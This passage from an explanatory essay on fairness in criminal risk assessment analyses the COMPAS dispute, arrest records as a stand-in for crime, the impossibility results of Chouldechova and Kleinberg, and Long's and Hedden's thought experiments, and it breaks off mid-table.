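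Predictive values depend on how common the outcome is in the sample, so they do not carry over from one set of defendants to another. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) makes this point about COMPAS's separate score for violent crime. In Broward County, where 17% of the sample had a new arrest for violence, 47% of flags were correct. The paper gives 2% to 5% as the typical share of defendants arrested for a violent felony before trial. At those rates, a flag that distinguished equally well between defendants who are arrested and those who are not would be correct only 8% to 18% of the time.

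### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

Everyone in the dispute so far had treated a new arrest as a new crime. But police fail to catch many people who commit crimes, and they sometimes arrest innocent people. If they catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in another, the measured error rates for the two groups will be wrong by different amounts.

Suppose two groups, E and F, each contain 1,000 defendants and behave identically. In each group, 400 defendants reoffend, and a risk tool flags 60% of them. It also flags 20% of the 600 who do not reoffend. The police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in group E but only 50% of those in group F, and being flagged does not affect a person's chance of arrest.

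| | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, arrested | 320, of whom 192 flagged | 200, of whom 120 flagged |
| Reoffended, not arrested | 80, of whom 48 flagged | 200, of whom 120 flagged |
| Did not reoffend | 600, of whom 120 flagged | 600, of whom 120 flagged |
| True false positive rate | 120/600 = 20% | 120/600 = 20% |
| Measured false positive rate | 168/680 = 25% | 240/800 = 30% |

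An auditor with only arrest records would count uncaught reoffenders as innocent, and every flag on one of them as a mistake. Group F has more uncaught reoffenders, so the tool seems to treat it worse. The more heavily policed group has the lower measured false positive rate here, although many people would expect heavier policing to inflate that rate.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, applied this reasoning to the COMPAS data. They asked what would follow if Black and white defendants really reoffended at the same rate, and the police had caught every Black reoffender but missed some white ones. On the journalists' original counts, about 296 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest would have reoffended without being caught. If COMPAS flagged these people as often as it flagged the white reoffenders who were caught,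 155 of its 349 apparent false positives would have been correct flags. The true false positive rate for white defendants would be 194/1,192, or 16%, and the racial gap in false positive rates would be wider than *Machine Bias* reported.

We don't know how many of the uncaught reoffenders COMPAS flagged, but the formulas of Fogliato and colleagues put the white false positive rate between 4%, if it flagged all 296, and 29%, if it flagged none. Even the higher figure is well below the 44.8% for Black defendants. On these assumptions, the error rates would differ even if both groups reoffended at the same rate, so the familiar explanation that Black defendants reoffend more often is incomplete.

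Northpointe's defence is more fragile. If 155 more of the flagged white defendants had in fact reoffended, the flag would be right for 77% of flagged white defendants but only 63% of flagged Black defendants, and the company's claim of equal reliability would fail. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that just 20 uncaught white reoffenders, all with a score of 8, would be enough for COMPAS to fail a standard test of calibration.

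All of this depends on which group the police catch more often, and that varies with the crime. For drug offences, the evidence suggests that police enforce the law more heavily against Black people, who are more than twice as likely to be arrested although surveys suggest that white people use and sell drugs at least as often. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined police reports of violent crimes from 16 states, not including Florida. White offenders were generally more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for assault and robbery, largely because police forces that dealt with more Black offenders made arrests in a smaller share of cases. Arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for both groups.

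If Broward's police missed more Black reoffenders than white ones, correcting the records would probably have the opposite effect. Some of the 805 Black defendants who seem wrongly flagged would turn out to have reoffended, which could shrink the gap in false positive rates. The general COMPAS score covers offences from misdemeanours to murder, so it is hard to guess whether undetected offences make the gap look larger or smaller overall.

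Policing can also affect the scores, because past arrests make a person look riskier. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* reports that, in its test of the violent-crime score, Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants, and their false positive rate was 2.9 times as high (14.2% against 4.9%). This fits the paper's theory that heavier surveillance multiplies false positives, although the paper says the comparison does not establish the cause. Heavy policing could therefore raise a group's actual false positive rate through its effect on the scores, while lowering the measured rate through its effect on recorded outcomes.

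Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that COMPAS is biased as a measure of reoffending, regardless of how well it measures rearrest. They point out that there are no reliable data on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. This is a good reason not to treat the 51% and 39% as facts about behaviour, but it also makes their conclusion harder to prove, because there is no reliable record of reoffending to check the scores against.

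### People with no outcome

ProPublica left out people who had neither a new arrest nor two years out of custody, because there is no way to observe whether someone in custody would have been arrested again if released. Lenders likewise can't observe whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid. Leaving these defendants out was reasonable, but it can exclude the people a wrong high-risk flag hurts most, those who are detained because of it.

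Suppose 340 defendants would all stay out of trouble if released, and a tool flags 100 of them. Its false positive rate is 29%. If judges hold 40 of the flagged defendants for the whole two years and release everyone else, the auditor sees only the 300 people released, 60 of them flagged, and reports a false positive rate of 20%. If judges detained flagged defendants of one race more readily than those of another, the measured gap between the races' false positive rates would change without any change to the tool.

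### The case in 2026

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai wrote in August 2026 that COMPAS is widely used and that courts and parole boards across the United States rely on such tools. Atkinson and Casagrande (2026), who surveyed research on bias in algorithmic risk assessment, report growing discussion of machine learning in the field.

The 2026 reanalyses of COMPAS still use the Broward files, which Barenstein described in 2019 as perhaps the most widely used data in research on algorithmic fairness. Error rates calculated from these files describe people booked into jail in one Florida county in 2013 and 2014, so they may be a poor guide to how COMPAS performs elsewhere or today.

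## Mathematical proofs: what equal error rates rule out

COMPAS came close to passing Northpointe's test and clearly failed ProPublica's. Psychologists had run into the same kind of conflict 45 years earlier. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, they began to ask whether admissions and hiring tests were biased against Black candidates. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) retraces the debate. T. Anne Cleary called a test biased if a single formula for predicting grades from scores consistently predicted grades that were too high or too low for one group. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that this overlooked the different error rates that arise when base rates differ. He wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in every group. Nancy Cole proposed in 1973 that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection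 whatever their group, which requires equal false negative rates but not equal false positive rates. Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered equalizing both rates in 1976.

Richard Darlington had already proved in 1971 that such standards conflict. He restated each one as a condition on the correlation between a candidate's group and her test score. Suppose the correlation with later success is 0.2 for group membership, the value Darlington used in his graph, and 0.5 for test scores.

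| Standard | Required correlation between group and score |
|---|---|
| Cleary: the same score predicts the same success in every group | 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 |
| Thorndike: selections are proportional to successes | 0.2 |
| Among equally successful people, group makes no difference to the score | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Group and score are unrelated | 0 |

The third standard is the forerunner of equal error rates. It agrees with Cleary's only if the test predicts success perfectly or if group and success are uncorrelated. The less accurately the test predicts success, the more the two standards differ. If scores had a correlation of only 0.3 with success, Cleary's standard would require a correlation of 0.67 between group and score, while the third standard would require 0.06.

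### The equation behind the COMPAS dispute

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) explained the COMPAS figures with one equation. To derive it, take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them have the trait and (1 − p)N do not. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

correct flags = pN × (1 − FNR)

wrong flags = (1 − p)N × FPR.

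If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. With a PPV of 60%, for example, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones. Dividing the second line by the first therefore gives

(1 − p) × FPR / (p × (1 − FNR)) = (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The derivation does not depend on how the tool works or whom it judges. For the bank's group A, the identity gives 0.4/0.6 × 120/300 × 0.75 = 20%, as before.

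If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, only the first factor, p/(1 − p), can differ between them, so their false positive rates must differ whenever their base rates do. Suppose COMPAS had had a PPV of 61% and a false negative rate of 37.4% for both Black and white defendants in Broward County, each value lying between the two groups' actual figures.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
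|---|---|---|
| Base rate, p | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| p/(1 − p) | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.626 | 0.626 |
| False positive rate | 42% | 26% |

ProPublica found false positive rates of 44.8% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, a gap of 21 percentage points. A tool that was equally reliable for both groups and missed the same share of future arrests in each would still have produced a gap of 16 points. With the original base rates, such a tool's false positive rate for Black defendants has to be 1.6 times the white rate. Barenstein's correction of the data makes the conflict slightly worse, raising that ratio to about 1.8.

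When base rates differ, an imperfect tool can have equal error rates and equal PPV across groups only if it never flags anyone wrongly. A tool that flags half of the people with the trait in every group, and nobody else, has a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in each. But its clearances would still be less reliable in the group with the higher base rate, so it would fail the other requirement of predictive parity.

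Chouldechova calculated the size of this tradeoff for COMPAS. If we hold the PPV for Black defendants at the white figure of 59% and lower their false positive rate to the white rate, their false negative rate has to rise from 28% to about 70%. COMPAS would then miss most of the Black defendants who were later arrested again. Chouldechova thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the PPVs differ, since even a small difference allows a wide range of error rates.

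She also calculated how unequal error rates could affect defendants' penalties. If a court gives every flagged defendant the same extra penalty, the average penalties of Black and white defendants who do not reoffend differ by the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the extra penalty were two years in prison, then at the Broward rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about five months more on average than white defendants who would not. This would happen even if a flag were equally reliable for both groups.

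### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity applies to yes-or-no predictions. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They considered calibration within groups and two conditions they call balance. The balance conditions require both groups to have the same average score among people who have the trait, and also among people who do not. They showed that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

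The idea of the proof is short. Let y be the average score of people with the trait and x the average score of people without it, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. In a group with base rate p, the average score overall is py + (1 − p)x. Calibration forces this average to equal p. If ten people score 0.8, for instance, their scores add up to 8, and calibration means that 8 of them have the trait. The same holds at every other score, so the scores in a group add up to the number of people with the trait. Hence py + (1 − p)x = p, or

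x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

Suppose people with the trait have an average score of y and people without it have an average score of x. If the scores are calibrated, x is two-thirds of 1 − y in a group with a base rate of 40%, and a quarter of 1 − y in a group with a base rate of 20%. If y is 0.7 in both groups, x must be 0.2 in the first and 0.075 in the second, so people without the trait get different average scores depending on their group. The same x and y can satisfy both equations only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and many values of x and y satisfy them.

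When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but not every score does. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of assigning everyone the base rate as their score, which meets the conditions but is useless for telling people apart.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to one of the two exceptions. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a bound on the average error of such a score. The Broward base rates are 12 points apart. Suppose a calibrated score's averages differ between the groups by at most 2 points among people with a new arrest and at most 2 among people without one. On average, that score would have to be within 2/12, or about 17 points, of the truth, counting a new arrest as 100 and no new arrest as 0. A score that gave every defendant his group's base rate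 would be off by about 50 points.

The theorem applies however the scores are produced. A judge who scored each defendant's risk without software would face the same conflict.

Scores can be calibrated and still have equal error rates at a particular threshold, although people often summarize the result as a conflict between the two. At a threshold of 0.35, the bank's scores for groups A and B had equal error rates, and the applicants above the threshold had calibrated scores of 0.8 and 0.4. If the remaining applicants had calibrated scores of 0.25 or 0, the bank's scores would meet both conditions.

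| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate at a threshold of 0.35 | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate at a threshold of 0.35 | 25% | 25% |
| Average score of those who would default | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Average score of those who would repay | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The scores are calibrated within groups and the error rates are equal, but the average scores are not balanced. A person's score equals the share of thresholds between 0 and 1 that fall below it, so if error rates were equal at every threshold, the averages would be equal too. The theorem therefore rules out equal error rates at all thresholds at once, but not at the single threshold a bank uses. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn 2023) cites work by Reich and Vijaykumar showing that scores can be calibrated and error rates equal if the data on both groups are good enough. By Chouldechova's identity, having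 both makes the bank's refusals much less reliable in group B than in group A.

### How risk is spread within a group

Both results start from unequal base rates, but error rates can also differ when base rates are equal. Suppose the bank has two more groups, H and J, each with 1,000 applicants, 30% of whom would default. Each applicant's score is exactly their probability of defaulting, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.5.

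| | Group H | Group J |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.1 | 150 applicants | 450 applicants |
| Score 0.3 | 750 applicants | 250 applicants |
| Score 0.6, refused | 100 applicants | 300 applicants |
| Base rate | 300/1,000 = 30% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 60/100 = 60% | 180/300 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 40/700 = 6% | 120/700 = 17% |
| False negative rate | 240/300 = 80% | 120/300 = 40% |

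Good borrowers in group J are three times as likely to be refused as those in group H, although the base rates are equal, a refusal is equally reliable in both groups, and the bank treats people with the same risk alike. The groups differ only in how risk is spread. Most people in group H are close to the average of 0.3, while group J has more people with high or low risk.

This is a fuller version of Corbett-Davies and Goel's objection to error rates, the problem of infra-marginality. Economists look for discrimination at the margin, among people close to the threshold, because a stricter standard for one group would show up there. An error rate also counts people far from the threshold, so it depends on how many of them there are. We could not tell from group J's higher false positive rate alone whether the bank had set a stricter threshold for that group or whether more of its members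 were high-risk. To raise group H's false positive rate to group J's, the bank would have to refuse about 114 applicants in group H with a score of 0.3, while still approving everyone in group J with that score.

The Broward records show the same pattern. When Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated each defendant's risk of a new arrest for violence, their estimates ranked defendants about equally well within each group, with AUCs of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. But 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had such an arrest, and at a threshold of 25% the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. The best way to equalize the rates was to use thresholds of 17% and 31%. Their text assigns the lower threshold to Black defendants, but this must be a slip, because it would widen the gap and contradict their conclusion that white defendants would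 face too strict a threshold.

They then made the predictions for Black defendants less accurate. They merged low-risk and high-risk defendants and gave them all the average score, which left fewer people above the threshold. The false positive rates became equal when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. By then, the Black defendants still above the threshold were there through bad luck rather than because they were the riskiest.

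A group's false positive rate can fall even when the group is harmed. Suppose 1,000 defendants in a group would not commit a violent crime, and a tool wrongly flags 300 of them. The police then start arresting members of the group for minor drug offences and bring in another 500 people. None of them would commit a violent crime, and the tool clears them all. The false positive rate drops from 30% to 20%, although nobody in the group is better off.

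These examples count against treating a gap in error rates as proof of unfair treatment, but they do not make the gap meaningless, because the spread of risk depends partly on what the bank chooses to find out. With perfect information, every applicant would score 0 or 1. Group H's scores may cluster around 0.3 because the bank knows little about its members. At a threshold of 0.5 this helps group H's good borrowers, but at a threshold of 0.25 the bank would refuse 81% of them, compared with 42% in group J. Some supporters of equal error rates, including Hardt and colleagues, argue that the requirement gives designers a reason to collect better information about the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that error rates will usually differ even with good information if base rates do. That reply is strong for Broward County, but it does not apply to groups H and J, whose base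 rates are the same.

### Adding equal selection rates

Some organizations want equal selection rates as well as equal error rates. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, published in January 2026, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) show when a system can have both. A group's selection rate is made up of the people with the trait whom the system flags and the people without it whom the system flags:

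selection rate = p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR.

If the error rates are the same in two groups with base rates p₁ and p₂, subtracting one selection rate from the other leaves

difference in selection rates = (p₁ − p₂) × (1 − FNR − FPR).

When two groups have equal error rates, the difference between the rates at which they are flagged is zero only if their base rates are equal or if 1 − FNR equals FPR. In the second case, the system flags people with the trait exactly as often as people without it, so a flag gives no information about who has the trait.

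Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that invites some mortgage applicants to a full review. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. Each cell below lists the figure for experienced workers first, then young workers.

| Rule | Invited, of those who would repay | Invited, of those who would not | Invited, of everyone |
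|---|---|---|---|
| A lottery | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| Equal error rates | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% |
| Equal selection rates | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% |

Only the lottery treats the two groups equally in every column, and it turns away 70% of the people who would repay.

The conflict has practical consequences in the Netherlands, where investigators often test whether each group's share of the people selected matches its share of the population, for example when examining checks on student grants. Bargh and colleagues, who work for the justice ministry's research centre, prove that this is the same as comparing selection rates. An agency that insists on a match when base rates differ will get unequal error rates from any system that does better than random selection. Bargh and colleagues recommend examining base rates first. This is sensible but often difficult,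 because agencies tend to compare selection rates when they do not know who had the trait.

Matsui Smola and Smola put a number on the conflict. Suppose a decision has equal error rates in two groups, let p be the base rate of both groups together, and let D be the gap between their selection rates. Then the share of people the decision gets wrong is at least

min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − D/|p₁ − p₂|),

where min(p, 1 − p) is the smaller of the two values. For the bank's groups A and B, p is 30%, the base rates are 20 points apart and the selection rates 11 points apart. The bound is 0.3 × (1 − 11/20) = 13.5%, and the bank in fact gets 21.5% of applicants wrong. If it wanted to keep its error rates equal and get only 5% wrong, it would have to let the selection rates differ by at least 17 points. If it wanted equal selection rates too, it would get at least 30% wrong, which is no better than approving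 everyone.

The same paper collects the conflicts between the three families of tests, extending earlier results from the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. In the paper, each condition applies to the whole range of scores, and the base rates differ.

| Conditions imposed together | Scores that meet both |
|---|---|
| Equal selection rates and equal error rates | Only scores that carry no information about the trait |
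| Equal error rates and scores that mean the same in each group | Only perfect prediction |
| Equal selection rates and scores that mean the same in each group | None |

### Why a longer list of tests does not settle the matter

Matsui Smola and Smola's main theorem is that no finite list of criteria can certify that a system is fair. An auditor therefore can't certify fairness by dropping one of the conflicting conditions and checking many others. Unlike the earlier results, the theorem holds even when base rates are equal.

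A criterion here is any comparison of averages between two groups, such as their average score or the share of them flagged. Two groups can pass a criterion and still differ, as groups H and J show. Group J is group H with 500 people moved away from the score of 0.3, 300 of them down to 0.1 and 200 up to 0.6. An auditor who compared average scores would find no difference, but the share of people refused is three times as high in J as in H.

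The auditor can add the share refused to the list, but if people fall into enough categories, a similar change to the group can still go undetected. A list of m criteria imposes m conditions, and keeping the size of the group fixed imposes one more. With m + 2 categories, there are more numbers to adjust than conditions to meet, so there is always some way to change how many people are in each category while leaving every listed average the same. A further criterion would detect that change, but the same argument applies to the longer list, given enough categories.

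How much this matters depends on what "fair" means. Matsui Smola and Smola count a system as certified only if the data on the two groups have exactly the same distribution, which is a demanding standard. Two groups of borrowers might differ in how they spell their street names, but few people would call a lender unfair for that reason. Matsui Smola and Smola accept that whether a given difference matters depends on the use.

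The theorem also applies only to data that can take infinitely many values. COMPAS scores take only ten, so nine comparisons are enough to establish that two groups have the same distribution of scores. Even with richer data, a short list of well-chosen criteria can catch most of the difference. In Matsui Smola and Smola's experiments, the mathematically best two criteria captured all but about 10% of the squared difference between Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. Capturing as much took 12 criteria for men and women in a set of US income data and 30 for white and non-white Californians. But these criteria are abstract combinations of many features that an auditor would not normally think of.

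### Groups within groups

Similarly, a system can meet the same criterion for one set of groups and fail it for another. For example, it can have equal error rates by race and by sex and still make far more mistakes about Black women than about Black men. Suppose 400 people lack the trait, 100 in each combination of race and sex, and the system wrongly flags 80 of them.

| Wrongly flagged | Women | Men | Both sexes |
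|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 200 = 20% |
| White | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40 of 200 = 20% |
| Both races | 40 of 200 = 20% | 40 of 200 = 20% | 80 of 400 = 20% |

Suppose a system has a false positive rate of 30% for Black women and white men, and 10% for Black men and white women. An auditor who compared Black people with white people, and then women with men, could find a rate of 20% for all four groups. Kearns and colleagues showed in 2018 that auditing a few groups can miss unfairness to others in this way, and called the problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one side.

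Error rates can be checked for combinations of attributes as well, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Two yes-or-no attributes give four combinations, and ten give 1,024, many of which will contain too few people for a reliable rate. More groups also make the conflicts in this section harder to avoid, because the exception for equal base rates now requires every combination to have the same base rate. Black women and white men may well have different base rates even if Black people and white people as a whole do not.

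### What the proofs leave open

A proof that two measurements cannot both be equal across groups threatens fairness only if fairness requires both to be equal, and no proof in this literature tries to show that it does. Yet writers often call Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem and Chouldechova's result "the impossibility theorem", as if they had shown that no algorithm could be fair. In a 2018 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Green and Hu objected that this is "mistaking the map for the territory", because it treats a conflict between particular statistics as an impossibility of fairness in general.

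Corbett-Davies and Goel reach a similar conclusion from their objection to error rates. They regard the theorems mainly as conflicts between flawed definitions and see no deeper limit on fair prediction. The theorems pose no dilemma for someone who thinks fairness requires calibration but not equal error rates, or for someone who wants only equal error rates and does not mind if a flag is less reliable in one group. People who find both conditions compelling do face a dilemma, but they have an alternative to choosing between them. Both results take the base rates as given, and a government could shrink the conflict by reducing the difference in reoffending between groups.

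Patty and Penn offer one explanation of why both equal error rates and predictive parity appeal to people. They ask when someone would have reason to wish she belonged to the other group. Before the decision, a borrower who intends to repay has no such reason if good borrowers in both groups are equally likely to be refused. After the bank refuses her, the same is true if refused borrowers in both groups were equally likely to repay. Under certain assumptions, including that people's preferences do not depend on their group, the first standard corresponds to equal error rates and the second to predictive parity. This makes the conflict easier to understand, but it does not determine which point of view should count for more.

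The psychologist Thorndike also wrote in 1974 that judgments about the fair use of a test depend on one's values, and Robert Linn wrote in 1976 that the competing models contained values that researchers needed to address openly. Work on new definitions largely stopped soon afterwards. In 2001, Cole called the results disappointing because nobody had found a generally accepted way to decide whether a test was fair. Philosophers have since turned to invented cases that remove the complications of real data, such as Brian Hedden's example of people who each carry a coin.

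## Thought experiments: whether unequal error rates are unfair in themselves

In Broward County, unequal error rates came with unequal base rates, a history of racial discrimination and police records that may be distorted. Someone who finds COMPAS unfair could be reacting to any of these. Philosophers have therefore invented cases in which the error rates are unequal and nothing else seems to be wrong. If the system in such a case looks fair, unequal error rates alone do not make a system unfair.

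### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure. Anyone who acts on a prediction puts somebody at risk of a mistake. A judge may detain a harmless defendant or release a dangerous one. For Long, a fair procedure gives these risks their proper weight when setting the threshold for acting on a prediction.

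Suppose a wrongful flag does harm *a* and a wrongful clearance does harm *b*, each compared with the right decision. The threshold that minimizes expected harm is then *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is the general form of the rule in the lending example at the start. Long doesn't insist on minimizing expected harm, because needless detention may violate a person's rights as well as hurt him. He needs only the weaker claim that a threshold reflects how seriously someone takes each kind of mistake.

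Two groups should face the same threshold if mistakes are equally bad for their members, but the threshold can differ for a group if mistakes are worse for its members. Long thinks pretrial detention may well do more damage to Black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher threshold for them. But this reason concerns the harm detention does, and it would apply even if the two groups had the same base rate.

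Long uses the same reasoning to treat calibration as a requirement once the thresholds are right. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants, and a judge who doesn't know this detains everyone who scores 8 or more. The judge is in effect using a threshold of 80% for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants. By the formula, detaining at 80% means treating a wrongful detention as four times as bad as a wrongful release, while detaining at 60% means treating it as only one and a half times as bad. The judge therefore gives less weight to the freedom of Black defendants without meaning to. Long adds that calibration is not enough for fairness, since a calibrated tool may be needlessly inaccurate.

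Equalizing error rates usually requires different thresholds too, but for a reason unrelated to how harmful the mistakes are. This is why Long calls it an "incoherent standard". He imagines a county that uses COMPAS scores to give cash to defendants with a high risk of rearrest. The false positive rate is still higher for Black defendants, so to equalize the rates the county would have to raise their threshold and refuse some of them money that it gives to equally risky white defendants. If high scores led to jail instead, the same change would help Black defendants.

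A supporter of equal error rates might answer that only harmful mistakes count, which here means failing to pay people who will be rearrested. On the original Broward figures, the county would miss 48% of the white defendants who will be rearrested and 28% of the Black defendants who will be, so equalizing the rates would again shift money towards white defendants. To avoid this result, the supporter would have to say that unequal errors matter only when they fall on a disadvantaged group, which is a different principle.

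Long exaggerates when he writes that a calibrated score with a single threshold necessarily gives the group with the higher base rate a higher false positive rate. The bank's groups A and B are a counterexample, since their scores are calibrated and their false positive rates are equal. His objection still applies wherever the rates differ and someone changes the thresholds to equalize them.

### The student who wants to change sections

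Long's main example is a course with two discussion sections. Every paper deserves either an A or a B, and the grader sometimes gives the wrong one. In both sections, 80% of the Bs are deserved.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs the grader gives | 10 | 20 |
| Undeserved Bs | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 2/20 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |

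Filbert, in section 2, deserved an A but got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as an A student in section 1. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about his section. The grader would have read his paper the same way in section 1, so he has no reason to wish he had been there. Long argues more generally that a higher false positive rate gives people no reason to wish they belonged to another group. He concludes that if an inequality gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain of unfair procedure because of it, so it does not make the procedure unfair.

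A variation shows that the section with the lower false positive rate can even be the worse one to be in. If the grader is a little harsher in section 1 and gives 12 Bs there, 3 of them undeserved, then 25% of the Bs in section 1 are wrong, compared with 20% in section 2. Long argues that Filbert should therefore prefer section 2, although its false positive rate is still 40% and the rate in section 1 is only 15%.

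A grader who is equally good at recognizing A papers in both sections should misgrade about the same share of them in each. So unless the 10% and 40% error rates are due to luck, the A papers in section 2 must be harder to recognize, perhaps because more of them are borderline. Filbert's paper could still get the same grade in either section, which is what Long's reply requires. But Long also says that Filbert's risk of error was 20% in both sections, which is the share of Bs that are wrong. A student who knows that his paper deserves an A will want to know how often such papers get a B. The As are also less reliable in section 2, where only 6 of 10 are deserved, compared with 18 of 20 in section 1.

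Long suspects that equal false positive rates appeal to people because they resemble a fair lottery. Suppose the organisers of a caving trip know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough to go, but have places for only 120. A fair lottery gives each person the same 20% chance of missing out (Long's text has 25%, but 30 out of 150 is 20%). Men and women who could safely go are then excluded at the same rate. A judge cannot hold such a lottery among harmless defendants, because he does not know which defendants are harmless.

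Long accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. If a large share of the harmless people in a community are in jail, each further wrongful detention may do more damage there, which would justify a higher threshold for detention. Unequal rates can also be a symptom of a miscalibrated score or deeper inequality, so they can be a reason to look more closely.

### Coins in two rooms

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) describes a case in which each person is randomly given a weighted coin and randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It does not use the room assignments, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

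Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate (coins that land heads) | (9 + 1)/20 = 50% | (6 + 4)/20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
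| Negative predictive value | 7/8 = 88% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Selection rate | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |

In room A, 12 people get a prediction of heads. Of the 10 coins in the room that land tails, 3 belong to these people, so the false positive rate is 30%. Both error rates are higher in room B, although the base rates are equal, because the coins there are closer to 50/50 and so harder to predict. This is the infra-marginality problem again. The predictions don't depend on the room, so anyone who carried their coin to the other room would get the same prediction.

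Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria proposed as requirements of fairness, and the coin algorithm violates ten of them. It necessarily meets the other, calibration within groups, because each score is the coin's true chance. He concludes that none of the eleven is necessary for a predictive algorithm to be fair, "except perhaps Calibration Within Groups".

The "perhaps" matters because passing one test does not show that calibration is necessary for fairness. Hedden favours calibration for a separate reason. Without it, the same score would be evidence of different risks in different groups, which "seems to amount to" treating people differently because of their group. He also thinks calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness. He allows that violating any of the other ten criteria may be evidence of unfairness, for instance a sign that an algorithm relies on a stand-in for race.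 How strong the evidence is depends on the base rates and on how many clear and unclear cases each group contains.

Hedden has two replies to the objection that the coin algorithm is fair only because nothing depends on its predictions. First, we can attach payoffs to them. If everyone predicted to have heads had to pay ten dollars, a larger share of the people with tails would pay in room B, but nobody would pay because of their room. Second, he suggests that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. His example alludes to John Hope Franklin, a Black historian who was hosting a dinner at a club in 1995 when a woman mistook him for staff and asked him to fetch her coat.

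Hedden allows that a fair algorithm can still cause harm. He compares it to a congestion charge, which may burden poorer drivers most. A city could respond by cutting taxes for low earners instead of redesigning the charge. Similarly, a government could respond to the effects of a fair risk score by reforming criminal justice or by using different thresholds. He accepts that if such remedies are politically infeasible, there can be good reason to change or abandon even a fair algorithm.

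### What the coin case can prove

A single counterexample refutes a universal claim, even if the counterexample is artificial. If unequal error rates made every system unfair, the coin algorithm would be unfair, which is very hard to believe. But the argument set out earlier for the error-rate view concerns only groups such as races and sexes. Someone who holds this narrower view can agree with Hedden about the rooms.

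Hedden points out that races differ from rooms. Race is partly a social construction and has been a basis for oppression. It influences how people behave and which of their features an algorithm can use, whereas a room has no effect on a coin. He defends the simplification as a way to isolate the question, and it puts pressure on his opponents to explain what race adds. If they answer that past injustice makes the difference, he can reply that the wrong lies in that injustice rather than in the error rates.

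That reply does not settle the matter, because unequal errors might be unfair only when they add to an existing injustice, and a case without any history cannot test that possibility. Hedden also describes a version in which people have real features, some of them acquired unfairly, and the algorithm predicts real behaviour such as defaulting on a loan. But he still assigns people to the rooms at random, so the rooms have no influence on anyone's life.

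*People Are Not Coins*, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute has summarized, is a reply to Hedden. One difference between people and his coins is that nobody comes with an exact label. A bank estimates an applicant's risk from other people's records and decides how much to find out. Suppose a third room, K, holds 100 people with the same mix of coins as room A: 60 with a true chance of 0.75 and 40 with a true chance of 0.125. Whoever labelled the coins was careless and used only two labels.

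| Label | Coins that are really 0.75 | Coins that are really 0.125 | Expected heads |
|---|---|---|---|
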